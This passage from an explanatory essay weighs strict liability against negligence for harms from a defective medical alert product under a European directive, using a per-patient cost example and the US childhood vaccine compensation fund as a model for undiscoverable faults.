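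This is a strong objection to making companies pay for every harm, but the directive makes them pay only for harm caused by defects. An unavoidable miss won't count as a defect if courts compare the alert with what people can realistically expect, but the objection applies in full if they treat every missed patient like a smoke alarm that stayed silent in a fire. Much will depend on how the first cases interpret that provision.

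The main argument for strict liability is that somebody bears the cost of the harm under any rule, and the company can bear it more easily than a family can. In the earlier example, $2 million of harm remained after sensible testing. If the alert monitors 100,000 patients a year, the company can cover this by adding $20 per patient to its price, whereas a family may lose most of its income. The company also has the records and engineers to look for faults that no court would know to ask about. Under negligence, it gains little by finding these faults and may even prefer not to find them.

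For injuries caused by a defective product, strict liability seems the better rule, especially when the victim can't see inside the product. It works less well for undiscoverable faults, because the company could have done little about them and its liability is hard to insure. A compensation fund may suit these cases better. The United States set one up for childhood vaccines in the 1980s, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market, and pays for it with a small tax on each dose. The directive lets member states use similar schemes, preferably funded without public money, when a victim can't get compensation because nobody is liable. Under such a scheme, the family of the patient on the new drug could receive compensation even in a country that keeps the development risk defence.
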